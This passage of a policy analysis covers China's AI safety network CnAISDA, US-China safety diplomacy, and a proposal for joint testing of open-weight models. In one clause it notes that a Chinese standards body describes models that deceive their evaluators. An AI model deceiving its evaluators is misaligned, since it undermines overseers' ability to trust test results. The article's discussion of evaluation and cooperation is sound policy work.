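| Main work | Testing models and researching safeguards | Representing China abroad and advising the government |
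| Tests models itself | Yes | No, though some members do |

CnAISDA launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In October 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to Elmgren and colleagues. An official of China's economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs it, although the exact relationship is unclear.

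The network structure is politically useful because, as Singer and colleagues point out, the government did not have to choose among institutions with competing claims to expertise. Canada and France also built their institutes from existing bodies. But many observers had expected something stronger after a 2024 Communist Party document called for an "AI safety supervision system", and CnAISDA does not supervise anyone.

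It does give a platform to influential people, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. These are the right people for a foreign institute to discuss policy with, but to compare test results it would have to approach a member such as Shanghai AI Laboratory.

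CnAISDA's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. This is close to the original purpose of the British and American institutes. Without testers of its own, though, CnAISDA would have to rely on others to find out when a model had crossed one of these thresholds.

### Shared concern or shared words

Changes at Chinese institutions are part of the evidence that Chinese concern about frontier risks is real. CAICT added these risks to its benchmark, and TC260 now describes models that deceive their evaluators. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. AI Safety in China describes Chinese policy writers who cite the *International AI Safety Report* to argue that managing AI risks has become a global problem, and who think only China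 and the United States can lead the response.

Scientists from both countries have also signed joint warnings. In April 2026, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and others met at the Royal Society in London and called on governments to work together to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), their statement warned that non-state groups with limited skills could acquire some state-level hacking methods within a year.

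This evidence is less independent than it looks, because some of the same people are involved in several of these efforts. Bengio chairs the Safety Report. Yao and Zeng Yi are both leaders of CnAISDA, and Zeng also co-led the World Internet Conference report. Concordia AI's staff worked on both the Shanghai framework and the Safety Report. The similarities between the documents may therefore show that a small, well-connected group of experts agrees, and only indirectly that governments do.

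Sceptics point to the governments' last official AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024. That round, the only one under Biden, made no meaningful progress, and foreign ministry officials led the Chinese delegation instead of technical experts, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. An analyst told Axios that Beijing had used such meetings mainly to gather information about the United States (*Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026). Critics also expect China to use safety talks to complain about export controls. TC260's supply-chain entry, which officially classes export controls as a safety risk, gives some support to that suspicion.

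Chinese companies' promises are similarly hard to assess. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments in December 2024 that closely follow those AI developers made at an international summit in Seoul. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. They also found DeepSeek's absence from a second round of Chinese commitments notable. A reader disputed this in a comment under the article, saying that the second round was only a work plan and that DeepSeek had already reported on how it carried out the first.

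Safety measures that could drive away customers are better evidence that a company takes risks seriously than the commitments it signs. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that Moonshot AI's Kimi models had curbs on cyber offence. Both measures could lose a developer some customers, so it has less reason to adopt them just for appearances. They could also be a response to pressure from regulators, which would suggest that the regulators were serious.

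American intentions are no clearer. According to AI Safety in China, a White House official told the UN Security Council in 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. Officials from the two countries nevertheless held AI talks in September 2026. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) contrasts these talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. That month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel. In November, Trump again rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

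Both readings are probably right about different risks. Neither government gains if a criminal group attacks power grids or makes a virus. *Always under human control* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of the September summit referred to jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. Chinese experts also seem sincerely concerned about loss of control, but Chinese institutions disagree about how urgent it is. The two governments want different things on political content and export controls, and a shared vocabulary would not change that.

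### What joint testing would add

Joint testing would show whether the two countries' tests produce the same results, which comparing documents cannot show. The United States and Britain have already tested a Chinese model together, but without a Chinese partner. Open-weight models are a good place to start because anyone can download them, so neither side would have to ask a company for access.

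The institutes could use a small set of shared, harmless tasks alongside private tasks of their own. They would keep the private tasks secret and exchange only the verdicts, so neither would have to reveal its best hacking tests. The combination of results would then show where a disagreement comes from:

| Shared tasks | Private tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same scores | Same verdict | The finding does not depend on who tested the model |
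| Same scores | Different verdicts | The institutes use different tasks or thresholds |
| Different scores | Either | The set-ups differ, and the institutes should fix this first |

Agreement across many models would be stronger evidence. Suppose each institute tests 20 models for help with biological misuse and flags five as dangerous. If they chose at random, they would agree on 1.25 models on average, and would agree on four or more only about 0.5% of the time. Agreement on four would show that the tests were measuring something in common. That might only be general ability, so the institutes would also need to check whether they had mostly flagged the most capable models.

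Qiao and colleagues suggest starting with joint evaluations and exchanges about methods, then gradually moving towards accepting each other's results. They also want evaluators to separate a model's dangerous abilities from the risk that remains after safeguards. This distinction would help particularly with Chinese open-weight models, because an institute that tests the hosted version and one that tests the downloaded version can reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

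The main obstacles to cooperation are institutional. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on a trade blacklist. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but it is likely to make American researchers wary. The American testing centre has also stopped publishing its research. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that unless agencies can evaluate models and define thresholds, an agreement between leaders creates "a channel rather than a process". Britain may be an easier first partner, since it has a working institute and held its first government talks on AI with China in 2025, according to AI Safety in China.

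Joint tests would give sceptics stronger evidence than speeches, though they could not settle what a chatbot should say about politics or whether a government would restrict a model that failed. The analyst who spoke to Axios said the sign that China was serious would be technical experts taking part in the talks. A joint test would need such experts from both countries, and each government would have to decide whether to publish a bad result for one of its own companies.
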